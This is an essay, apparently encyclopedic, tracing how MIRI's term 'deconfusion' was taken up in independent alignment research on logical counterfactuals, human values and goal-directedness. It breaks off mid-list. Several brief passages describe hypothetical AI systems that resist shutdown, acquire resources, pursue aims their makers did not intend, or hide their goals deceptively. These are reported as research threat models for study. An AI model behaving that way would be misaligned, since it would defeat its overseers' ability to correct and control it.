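# How the term "deconfusion" spread through independent AI alignment research after 2018

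## What MIRI meant by deconfusion

In AI alignment, deconfusion means research that lets people think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, set out the idea in November 2018 to explain what he and his colleagues were trying to do. Independent researchers and forum writers then used the word for their own projects, on subjects ranging from human values to what it means for a system to have a goal.

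AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including ones far more capable than people, to pursue what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, as its chief executive Malo Bourgon recounted in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

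From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, optimization and reasoning are. Much of this work concerned embedded agency. Textbook theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment, but a real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about. It would be smaller than that world and have to reason about itself, and its parts could pursue conflicting goals. MIRI (2018) presented *Embedded Agency*, a sequence of posts by its researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, as the core introduction to the field.

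People in this area publish and criticise most of their work on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment researchers. Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, they often call their field preparadigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. A word for making progress under those conditions was clearly useful to them.

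### The definition and its examples

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) loosely defined deconfusion as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He found the idea hard to explain and relied on examples.

Soares's first example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor replaced the vague notion of an infinite amount with a definition under which two collections have the same size when their members can be paired one to one. If eight new items are put in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the longer list can still be paired with the old one, first with first and second with second,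 so 8 plus this infinity is the same infinity. Subtraction has no single answer, because removing every number from the list leaves nothing, while removing only the even numbers, of which there are equally many, leaves infinitely many. Infinity therefore can't be subtracted from both sides to get 8 = 0. By twenty, Soares had learned these concepts and could think about infinity without his earlier confusion, though he did not consider himself as clever as Cantor or the mathematicians of 1700. His main point was that one person can pass deconfusion on to another.

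Soares's second example was Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell. Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. Maxwell read Faraday and put the content into equations, which Soares counted as three lines. Soares found Archimedes even more striking, because he did useful work in calculus about two thousand years before it existed as a subject anyone could teach. In both cases, the field began to advance quickly only after someone turned the intuition into a formalism that many people could use accurately.

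Soares's third example was the discussion of AI risk itself. In 1998, he wrote, conversations about the risks of advanced AI tended to go in circles, and even serious thinkers said things that now sound confused. They objected that the economy was already superintelligent, that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't, or that people could just unplug it. Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Soares also claimed that machine learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after the main proponents of this concern had become sufficiently deconfused. He gave little evidence for this beyond the order of events, and the rise of deep learning in the same years could explain much of the change by itself.

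These examples support different standards. Cantor and Maxwell produced mathematics, whereas the change between 1998 and 2018 was mostly in the quality of arguments in ordinary prose. The definition covers both, so a researcher who borrowed it could aim at a theorem or a clearer essay and call either one deconfusion.

Soares also described a confusion that he still had. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat human champions at chess and Go, reason only about a board, which is one reason nobody needs to fear that they will take over the world. Some alignment difficulties seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say what the difference is. A correct physical picture of reality isn't required, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well enough about a forest they believed to be full of spirits. Perhaps the system must hold a small representation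 of the whole of reality, but then why does the hunter-gatherers' picture of the forest count when a chessboard does not? Soares suspected that these questions were badly framed.

Soares thought deconfusion mattered because engineers can produce powerful optimizers without understanding optimization. The unguided process of evolution produced human brains that pursue things only correlated with genetic fitness, such as ice cream, and that invented birth control. Training an AI system by brute force could likewise produce a system with aims quite different from the ones its makers trained it for. Soares thought concepts such as "optimization" and "aiming" were too unclear to allow the precision needed to prevent this. His case for deconfusion rests on two premises: that developers can reach general AI without clear concepts, and that they cannot make it safe without them. He supported the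 first with the example of evolution, and the second mainly with his suspicion and his own difficulty in saying what the words meant.

### The record Soares pointed to

Soares believed that MIRI had already succeeded at this kind of research. He gave it some credit for two general conclusions: that accidents with advanced AI are an important risk, and that an aligned AI is possible at least in theory. An argument about Gandhi supports the second. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, and likewise an agent with good goals has reason to keep them. The more technical items on his list were these:

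- Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.
- Functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in an exact copy of the agent.
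- Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. They escape paradox by answering some questions at random.
- Robust cooperation is a result about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single round if each looks for a proof that the other will.
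- Corrigibility, the Löbian obstacle and subsystem alignment are problems that MIRI stated early. They concern, in order, how to build an AI that lets people correct it, how a system that relies on proofs can trust a successor that uses the same rules of proof, and how to keep the parts of a system from working against the whole.

Soares used logical induction as his model example of deconfusion. A few years earlier, nobody could write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and logical induction provided one. Soares valued that change more than the particular algorithm and theorems, which he openly said machine learning researchers did not use and were not meant to use.

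### What Soares left open

The 2018 post also announced new research, which MIRI had begun in 2017. The researchers sought new foundations for optimization as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections. They also hoped to identify parts of cognition that people could inspect as cognition, and they were building software to test their intuitions about alignment problems. Soares presented this work as another way of pursuing deconfusion, so the term covered both MIRI's older mathematical work and a programme that was hiring software engineers.

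Soares gave no procedure, so anyone outside MIRI who wanted to do the same got little practical help. He observed that small, often isolated groups had made many of the advances he admired, and that some confusions cannot clear up until others have. The nearest thing to a method predates the post. According to *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), a retrospective on alignment research, Soares in 2015 named a guiding question for this work: what would researchers still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler"? For instance, a researcher can suppose that she has unlimited computing power and notice that she still could not write the program she wants. This is a good way to find a confusion, but it doesn't show her how to resolve it.

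Soares also did not offer much of a test for success. He wrote that, for the time being, people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. MIRI's staff had their own models of which short-term feats indicate progress, but he did not spell them out. He added that clearing up a confusion usually leaves behind a statement that sounds obvious, so it is hard to show that anything has happened. Anyone who borrowed the term would face the same difficulty. He apologised that his own academic papers did a poor job of explaining what had confused him before he wrote them.

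MIRI decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that a real theory of optimization might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI, and he said that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about publishing. He acknowledged that the policy would hurt collaboration with outsiders who were also pursuing deconfusion.

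Some of those outsiders responded at once, in the comments on Rob Bensinger's LessWrong linkpost *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, understood the reasons for secrecy but was frustrated that he might rediscover what MIRI already knew. John_Maxwell supported the aim and offered a small piece of deconfusion himself, without access to MIRI's private work. He argued that MIRI was confusing itself with the word "optimization", which its researchers used both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent's reshaping of the world to suit its preferences. He thought these two activities had little in common.

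### What became of MIRI's programme

The new directions lasted about three years. MIRI put substantial resources into them. MIRI (2019) expected its research team to reach twenty people early in 2020, and it spent over $7 million that year. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the part of the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the researchers had executed it badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Speed was part of the problem, because he thought the field was working to a deadline.

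This verdict applied to the research that began in 2017. MIRI's work on agent foundations continued, and its public results in 2020 included Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames are Garrabrant's account of agency, in which the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism is Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. Soares and Yudkowsky nonetheless grew more discouraged. By 2022 they felt that their past alignment research had failed overall, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to take up. Their main complaint about the older lines of research was that results were coming too slowly to matter.

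Bourgon confirmed the change of course in January 2024, writing in the 2024 update that policy and communications would come before research and that the field had made little progress relative to what was necessary, "including at MIRI". By then, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people at their current level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that the team's two founders had become steadily more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

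MIRI has not returned to its earlier research focus. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes the organization as a communications team and a governance team that also does a small amount of technical alignment research. According to *rcc's Shortform* (2026), MIRI launched a public campaign about the risk of extinction in November 2026, with plans for cinema showings. At the start of December 2026, the updates on MIRI's front page were policy memos, appeals to the public and news about AI.

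Opinions of the older research differ, even among people who took part in it. One MIRI employee, speaking personally in the comments on the fundraiser, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, but said that a later research push had led to essentially nothing. An early contributor, whose main result is cited in a MIRI paper on cooperation, was less positive in the comments on *What just happened? A Retrospective of AI Alignment* (2026). He loved agent foundations as mathematics and philosophy, but saw little connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are now building.

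### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare MIRI's work with the projects that later adopted the term: which confusion the researchers named, what they produced, what would have counted as failure, and whether anyone else used the result.

For logical induction, the confusion, the product and the use are all fairly clear. The confusion was how a reasoner can hold sensible probabilities about mathematics it has not yet worked out. The work produced a formal criterion for doing this and an algorithm that meets it. Its users were mostly in the research community that produced it, where Demski was still working out its implications in 2020 in the essay *Radical Probabilism*.

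It is much harder to say what would count as failure. Soares gave no sign in 2018 of what would make him abandon the new directions, and when he did abandon them he cited lost hope and slow progress. One commenter on the 2024 update argued that even these were not evidence of failure, because conceptual progress is often invisible from outside until it arrives all at once, as it did with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. This may well be true, but it would mean that years without visible results can never count against a project. A researcher could avoid the problem by saying in advance what the clarified concept is for, and Adam Shimi, an independent researcher, later made that a requirement in his definition of deconfusion.

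## First borrowings: logical counterfactuals and human values

Before Shimi set that requirement, two writers outside MIRI had put "deconfusing" in the titles of their projects without defining the word. Chris Leong wanted to clarify what it means to say that an agent could have chosen differently, and Gordon Seidoh Worley what human values are.

### A choice that is already a mathematical fact

Leong's subject, logical counterfactuals, comes from Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque one. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose that the agent is a deterministic program and that the predictor has read its code. If the program outputs "take one box", that is a mathematical fact, like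 the result of a sum, and the predictor can work it out in advance. But to choose well, the agent has to compare its options, so it has to ask what would have happened if it had taken two boxes. This question is a logical counterfactual because it supposes that a logical fact is false.

The answer determines which choice looks better. A follower of causal decision theory imagines changing the act while everything before it stays the same. The opaque box is then still full, so taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out MIRI's theory of that name, in which an agent that imagines switching to two boxes also imagines the prediction changing to match. The opaque box is then empty, so taking both boxes brings only $1,000, which is $999,000 less than taking only the opaque box.

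This second way of imagining the switch requires the agent to suppose a contradiction, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The 5-and-10 problem shows how this can go wrong for a program that knows its own code and can take $5 or $10. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true simply because its first half is false. A program that searches for proofs about its own actions might prove that statement, take the $5 because of it, and so make it true.

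In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), MIRI's researchers asked which laws of logic would break in such a supposition, and they were not sure that the question was meaningful or that a satisfactory method existed. Two years later, in *Functional Decision Theory*, they still had no satisfying account of how to do this reasoning in practice. They considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because the human brain shows that reasonable heuristics exist.

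### Leong's scheme

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) thought the philosophical foundation was missing too, and tried to supply it. The title seems to be an afterthought. Rohin Shah (2019) listed the post as "Clarifying Logical Counterfactuals" in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, a weekly digest of alignment research. The word "deconfusing" does not appear in the body of Leong's post, and the post does not have LessWrong's deconfusion tag.

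Leong started from the premise that an alternative worth considering must be consistent, and he called such an alternative a raw counterfactual. To construct one, a person makes a causal model of the world and alters it so that the parts still fit together. A causal decision theorist instead changes the model only from the moment of choice onward. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means imagining someone who is disposed to betray others until the decision and then magically cooperates. The inconsistency is usually harmless because some longer, consistent story has the same payoffs. It causes trouble in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has examined the person's past character, which the inconsistent story leaves unchanged.

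Functional decision theory removes most of the inconsistency, because its user changes the prediction along with the act. But if the agent's decision function f returns the action a in situation x, the user still has to suppose that f(x) = b, which is a contradiction. Leong proposed replacing f with a different function f′, for which f′(x) = b is true, everywhere that f occurs, including in the predictor's calculation. The question is then about a similar agent that really does take two boxes. Such agents leave with $1,000 and one-boxers leave with $1,000,000, so an outside observer would recommend one-boxing without supposing anything false about f.

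In a harder variant called Transparent Newcomb, the box that may hold the million is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it predicts that an agent who sees the million will take that box alone. An agent that sees the million can therefore infer that it will take only that box. No other action is consistent with what it knows, so strictly speaking it has nothing to decide.

Leong proposed that the person analysing the problem erase the information about what the agent will do. This also means erasing the fact that the box is full, because a full box reveals the agent's choice. That leaves a set of possible agents. Those who one-box see the million and receive it, while the others see an empty box and receive $1,000, so one-boxing is better. Leong himself noted that the predictor must predict what a two-boxer would do in front of a full box, a situation no two-boxer can ever be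 in. He solved this by letting the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that merely represents the impossible situation.

He treated the 5-and-10 problem the same way. If the agent keeps the knowledge that it maximizes its winnings, it can only take the $10. If it forgets this, it can consider taking the $5 with any probability p. The expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero. The agent therefore takes the $10, and no misleading proof prevents this.

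Erasing too much causes problems when the agent has later choices to make. Leong imagined a version of Transparent Newcomb in which one-boxers then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. If the analyst has erased everything about how the agent decides, one-boxing no longer has a single payoff, because some one-boxers will take the smaller sum. Leong's solution was to evaluate policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy in this example is to take two boxes and then the $10 million.

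Leong said that all of this was informal. He did not state how f′ must resemble f, and he left the questions of when erasure is possible and how to do it in general to future work. These gaps matter because in each of his examples a reader can already see which answer is sensible and choose what to erase accordingly, so the examples don't show that the method would produce that answer by itself.

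### The objection that forgetting explains too little

The main critic in the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, apparently Abram Demski of MIRI, made much the same complaint. Leong had written that a criterion for what to forget would solve logical counterfactuals with no further work. The critic replied that forgetting has so many free parameters that this hardly reduces the problem, and that one could equally say a theory of logical counterfactuals would solve decision theory with no further work. Leong admitted to exaggerating slightly, but thought that critics could not expect much more at such an early stage and that deontology and virtue ethics also have many free parameters.

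They also disagreed about who has to do the forgetting. Leong wanted a way for an outside observer to judge an agent's decision. His critic wanted to know how an agent inside the world, without such an observer, should reason about actions it can predict it won't take. One of the critic's examples was a predictor that cooks only dinners it expects the guest to eat. A guest who is served a bad dinner can infer that he will eat it, but he should still be disposed to refuse bad dinners, because then the predictor never serves them. On this view, an action that contradicts what the agent knows can still have consequences, so a theorist shouldn't erase the contradiction. They eventually agreed that they differed largely over what to investigate first, though the critic still thought Leong's approach took too little account of the agent's place inside the world.

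This exchange also contains the nearest thing to a test of success. Leong wrote that it would be substantial progress to have a clear criterion by which an outside evaluator could say whether an agent had decided well. It is harder to find anything he would have counted as failure. In the post, he suggested that if no erasure yields consistent alternatives, there was no decision problem, which places a possible counterexample outside the theory. In the comments, he expected to learn something even from finding out there is no good way to decide what to forget. That is a fair attitude for someone exploring an idea, and he said he was still trying to find out whether the direction was useful at all.

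### From erasure to circular counterfactuals

Later in 2019, Leong changed his mind about parts of the scheme. He came to regard consistent counterfactuals as one especially useful model among others. In November, he wrote in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* that requiring an agent to forget it had seen a full box had always felt shaky and was not the best way to frame the situation.

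Leong took up a more general idea in *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, from June 2021. He asked why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as expecting the world to explode if they publish a post. The obvious answer, that such agents would do badly, depends on comparing how different agents fare across several possible worlds, and so already assumes which worlds are possible. An agent that starts from one set of possible worlds will therefore tend to conclude that agents who use the same set decide best. Leong concluded that people can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning.

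Leong did not think this made the concept worthless. He compared his view to Immanuel Kant's claim that people necessarily interpret the world through certain basic concepts, except that evidence can revise Leong's starting points. Kant thought people know space and time prior to experience, and Einstein's physics later changed how people understand them. Still, the argument gives no way to choose between two agents who each approve of their own set of worlds. Leong saw a version of this difficulty. He felt certain that he had dramatically improved his understanding, but he could not see how to turn it into a concrete theory, or even say clearly how the insight helped. Soares had valued deconfusion largely because one person can pass it on to another, which Leong could not yet do with his new understanding.

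Leong then offered $1,000 for the best post on the circularity idea, whether it worked out the consequences for decision theory, weighed the arguments or reviewed the philosophical literature. In April 2022 he announced that the winner was a LessWrong user called tailcalled, whose post criticised his claim. In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, tailcalled argued that people have made up counterfactuals but not causality. Organisms differ slightly in their DNA, and the real effects of those differences determine which survive, so selection favours agents that reason causally. This explains how creatures could come to have sensible counterfactuals without anyone choosing them by argument. It is less clear that it justifies them, and it was in trying to justify them that Leong had run into circularity. Judging by links, the prize did not start a wider discussion of the winning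 post. LessWrong lists three posts that mention it, all by Leong.

In July 2022, in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Leong explained that he had not known how to apply his insight and had been busy with a programming job and building up the AI safety community. A conversation with the researcher Stephen Casper had given him a concrete case to work on. Casper imagined someone outside the universe who uses causal decision theory to choose the code of an agent inside it, and finds that the agent should run functional decision theory. Leong thought that following a theory's advice to abandon it, though it seems odd, could be reasonable as a step in a process of revision, since people have to begin reasoning from somewhere. He wrote two more posts on the subject that year. In LessWrong's index of posts on *Counterfactuals*, which runs to April 2025, his last entry is from December 2022.

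The original scheme found few users, and nobody appears to have developed it into a formal theory. Many of the posts that link to *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* are Leong's own, and two others are fundraising appeals for the EA Hotel, which had supported him while he wrote it. In October 2019, one reader thought raw counterfactuals were close to the notion he wanted, but he saw no need for erasure and could find no further discussion of the idea. Others working on logical counterfactuals in these years, including Donald Hobson, Diffractor and DragonGod, published their own schemes. A comment from March 2026 links to Leong's post.

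### Worley's agenda for human values

Leong had at least started from a puzzle with definite payoffs. Gordon Seidoh Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, took on something much vaguer. He had prepared the text as notes for a session at a strategy meeting on advanced AI, and he described it as a summary of earlier thinking, with nothing new in it. His argument for the project has three premises:

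- People are confused about what they mean by human values.
- Building an aligned AI probably requires a mathematically precise understanding of the structure of values, though not necessarily of their content.
- People can't leave the discovery of this structure to an AI, because they would have to understand values well enough to check its answer.

Worley used "values" loosely for whatever people care about, including their tastes and intentions. The best existing models, he thought, represent values as preferences, which rank options, such as A over B and B over C. He saw several problems with this. An observer can infer preferences only from choices people have had to make, and only by assuming what counts as a sensible choice. General preferences, such as liking cake better than cookies, can be inconsistent, while a preference for cake right now gives little guidance about a new situation.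 Worley also worried about Goodhart's law, under which preferences, like other measures, tend to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for them.

Worley's alternative was to look at what happens before a choice. In his account, some process in a person decides how to act, and values are the inputs that determine its decision. Preferences come afterwards, as statistical regularities in the person's actions. He allowed one exception, which is that people can notice their own preferences and let them influence later decisions.

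Worley's best guess was that the inputs are valence, roughly how good or bad an experience feels, and more specifically valence as the minimization of prediction error. On this view, a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and works to keep the gap between prediction and sensation small. For example, someone whose body expects warmth but senses cold feels bad and puts on a coat. A preference-based model would record that this person chooses coats in winter. He wanted to model the feeling that led to the choice, which makes the study of values partly a problem for neuroscience.

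### Does alignment need a theory of values?

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the agenda for his newsletter, replied in the comments on Worley's post that he strongly agreed about the confusion but did not think people had to resolve it to align AI. He wrote that he and his friends are all confused about human values, yet his friends are more or less aligned with him. A superintelligent AI system that otherwise resembled them sounded broadly fine to him.

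Worley answered that friends are safe only because they have little power to optimize. A small mismatch between two people's values does little damage when neither can accomplish much, but a superintelligent system would pursue the mismatch until it was no longer aligned at all. He also thought the work was neglected and would take few resources, and said he would rather explore the question thoroughly and find the answer unnecessary than need it and not have it. Shah replied that most of this could be said for almost any research on AI risk, and that Worley had to show that this particular research was likely enough to be useful.

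Shah then asked whether it would be good for the world if one of his friends became ten times more intelligent. Worley expected it to be bad on balance. He argued that people's mistakes mostly cancel out because people are ineffective, and that great power had made some well-meant policies harmful, such as Stalin's collectivization of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalizations. He also accepted that humanity would be safer from itself if everyone were less intelligent. Shah did not share Worley's intuition. He thought a well-intentioned superintelligence could certainly make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones.

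Worley and Shah disagreed about how closely a powerful system's values have to match people's before its help becomes dangerous, and neither produced much evidence. Friendship shows that people can be aligned without a theory of values, but only when they have roughly equal power. Dictators are a poor test of Worley's view because, as Shah had said before he heard the examples, they may not mean well and may spend much of their power on staying in office. Shah's other objection was harder to answer. Worley wanted to model the processes that generate values, and Shah remarked that it is much easier to model humans than the evolution that produced them. Worley granted that his approach was harder, but he was betting that the easier methods would fail and was preparing for that case.

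Charlie Steiner, another commenter, accepted that the brain plausibly uses valence as a single measure for rating decisions and predictions. But he argued that what people call values belongs to a higher level of description, at which an observer treats a human as an agent with preferences, and that an AI should learn values at that level. He also rejected the premise about checking the answer, since people could trust an AI's conclusion if they had good reason to trust the process that led to it. Worley conceded that his model was a first pass with a lot of hand-waving. He said he did not know how to make the best case for valence, which appealed to him because it fitted many of his other models of the world.

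Worley was clearer than Leong about the purpose of his research, which was to specify what an AI should be aligned with, but no clearer about what would count as failure. He wrote in his notes that many models fit the same data and that such work usually explains behaviour after the fact instead of predicting it, so it is hard to know whether a model is right. He named no observation that would count against valence, though he hoped the session would persuade him that some of the agenda was wrong or insufficient, and he told Steiner he was keen to find out where the model failed.

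No one appears to have expressed the model mathematically or tested it. Posts that mention Worley's agenda include Shah's newsletter, a guide to alignment resources and *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, an essay by Adam Shimi, who was by then running his own deconfusion project.

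## The goal-directedness project, 2020 to 2021

Shimi's project left the fullest public record of any deconfusion project outside MIRI. He and his collaborators, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang, published their early guesses, a survey of existing ideas and a set of formulas. Shimi later wrote that he had approached part of the work the wrong way. In *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, a series of posts from 2020, Shimi, Collman and colleagues aimed to formalize the intuitions behind goal-directedness and to find out how it bears on AI safety. Goal-directedness is, roughly, the property of a system that acts as if it were trying to bring about some outcome.

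### Why the concept seemed to matter

Many arguments about AI risk begin with someone giving a powerful AI system a slightly wrong goal, which the system then pursues in ways nobody wanted. Staying switched on and controlling more resources help with almost any goal, so the system will tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources. Alignment researchers call these aims convergent subgoals. In four posts from December 2018 and January 2019, Rohin Shah asked whether a highly capable AI system must have goals at all. If not, developers might avoid these dangers by building a system without them.

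A common argument that very intelligent systems will inevitably have goals uses the idea of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to the argument, such a system would act as though it were maximizing some utility function, because otherwise its preferences would be inconsistent and others could exploit it. Shah pointed out that every system acts this way. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. The argument therefore can't be used to predict whether a system will resist being switched off. Shah had no alternative definition of goal-directedness, and he said his own use of "goal-directed" relied on fuzzy intuitions.

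Adam Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020) argued that a clearer concept of goal-directedness would help every approach to alignment he knew of. For example, people who inspect neural networks for dangerous properties need to know which property to look for. Another example was the theory of mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves search for the best way to achieve some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, had developed this theory assuming that the objective is written explicitly inside the system. Real systems may not work like that, and Shimi hoped that some of the theory would also apply to a broader class of goal-directed systems.

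Shimi took the word "deconfusion" from Soares's 2018 post. He thought a perfect formalization would be nice but was not required. His long list of uses was a good argument for caring about goal-directedness, but it helped him less in choosing a definition, because one that suits people who inspect neural networks might not suit those who study learned optimizers.

### Five tests for a definition

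In January 2021, Shimi, Campolo and Collman published a literature review that covered alignment research, philosophy and psychology. They treated intuitions about goals somewhat as scientists treat experimental data, an approach that Vanessa Kosoy had suggested. A definition should agree with the intuitions in simple cases, and anyone who rejects one of them should have a good reason. The authors did not necessarily share all the intuitions they collected. They turned them into five tests:

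- **Goals.** A definition cannot count every utility function as a goal, since every system would then be goal-directed.
- **Explainability.** Knowing a system's goal should help people predict what it does. The more goal-directed the system, the greater the advantage of this kind of prediction over a purely mechanical one.
- **Generalization.** A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its surroundings change.
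- **Far-sightedness.** A more goal-directed system should take account of consequences further in the future.
- **Competence.** A goal-directed system needs only a minimal ability to achieve its goal, but a more goal-directed system should pursue its goal more efficiently.

The explainability test comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he thought the stance was justified when it predicted better or with less effort than physics or engineering would. Laurent Orseau and two co-authors had tried a version of this in toy environments, calculating whether a moving object was more likely to be an agent with a goal or a device following a simple rule. Their method classed an object that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a particular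 zone as an agent, as most people would.

More than fifty years of psychology supports the generalization test, with researchers contrasting flexible, goal-directed behaviour with habits that persist when circumstances change. Far-sightedness is a concern almost only in alignment research. The competence test allows for people who are bad at what they are trying to do, because a poor chess player may want to win as much as a good one.

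A thermostat set to 20 degrees passes the test on goals, because its goal is a simple condition of the room. But the goal adds almost nothing to an explanation of what the thermostat does. It can be used to predict that the heating will come on when the room cools, but so can the mechanical description, "on below 20, off above", which is just as short and also predicts what happens when someone holds a candle under the sensor. The thermostat copes with an open window by running the heating for longer, but if an electrician wires it to a cooler by mistake, it will go on cooling a cold room. It also takes no account of the future, so it will heat a room that the morning sun is about to warm. By these tests a thermostat has very little goal-directedness, although Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance even to thermostats.

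A strong chess program does much better. Someone who knows only that it plays to win can predict that it will beat a beginner, while a mechanical prediction would require working through the program's enormous calculations. It also handles positions that nobody has played before and looks many moves ahead. But all of this is true only on the board, and the program does nothing to stop someone from switching it off. Whether it counts as adaptable and far-sighted depends on which situations the tester includes, and the review did not settle this. The review also left open whether goal-directedness is a single quantity or an ordering in which some pairs of systems have no ranking, so there was no rule for combining the five results.

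### Definitions that the review compared

The authors then applied the tests to four existing proposals and found two of them promising. One makes Dennett's idea more precise by calling a system goal-directed if the most efficient way to describe it is as the maximizer of some utility function. This rules out the twitching robot, because a utility function that lists every twitch is about as long as a mechanical description of the robot. But nobody had yet said exactly how to measure the simplicity of a description.

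The other promising proposal, Kosoy's, is fully mathematical. It measures a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions, by how long a computer program must be to do at least as well at a given goal. A goal consists of a utility function and a set of prior beliefs about the world. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some goal, every policy that does at least as well needs a program at least g bits longer than the description of the goal. The twitching robot scores close to zero, because a description of its supposed goal is about as long as a program that produces the twitches. Kosoy also showed that if two policies have the same goal, the one with more goal-directed intelligence achieves more of it, which fits the efficiency part of the competence test. The authors thought the definition was too compressed to judge fully without more work.

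The researchers also concluded that existing concepts such as optimization could not replace goal-directedness. A growing tree, for example, counts as an optimizing system under one definition because it reliably pushes its surroundings towards a small set of outcomes, but it hardly satisfies the five tests.

### Should research start from the risk arguments?

Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, questioned the whole method in a comment. He wanted to look for a definition that makes the standard risk arguments work. If none exists, he wrote, the arguments are wrong. Shimi agreed that the purpose was to assess those arguments, but thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition could support them. He preferred to formalize what people seemed to mean by goal-directedness and then check whether the arguments still held.

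The next day, Shimi published a fuller case against what he called the backward approach, which starts from the uses of a concept and works back to a definition. He had tried it on Stephen Omohundro's arguments for convergent subgoals. Omohundro assumes that a goal-directed system will do things that clearly improve its ability to reach its goals. Shimi thought this was the property he was trying to define, so he could not use the arguments to define it.

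One commenter replied that nobody should expect a formal definition of agency, any more than of tables or democracy, and that it would be better to ask which traits make an AI system dangerous and what kinds of training produce them. Shimi conceded that his distinction between the two approaches had been getting shakier, but he still wanted to find a core concept before adapting it to AI safety.

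### Four numbers for every goal

Shimi attempted his own formalization in March 2021. He planned to start by assuming that a researcher knows everything a system would do in every possible environment, and asking which facts about this behaviour matter. He would then look for ways to estimate those facts from the system's internal structure. Richard Ngo, whose criteria for goal-directedness the review had discussed, had argued that observed behaviour is not enough, because a deceptive system could hide its aims. Shimi addressed this by considering all possible behaviour, including what the system would do once it stopped pretending.

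In his scheme, a goal specifies which states the system should reach in each environment. The shortest description of the goal must be shorter than the shortest program for the system itself, so a goal cannot simply be a record of whatever the system does. Each goal then receives four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Complexity** is 1 − 1/K, where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal.
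- **Generalization** is how often the system reaches the goal when a route to it exists, minus a correction for goals that random actions would soon reach anyway.
- **Efficiency** is the number of steps that the best policy needs, divided by the number the system takes.
- **Explainability** is how closely the system's actions match those of an agent trained to pursue the goal.

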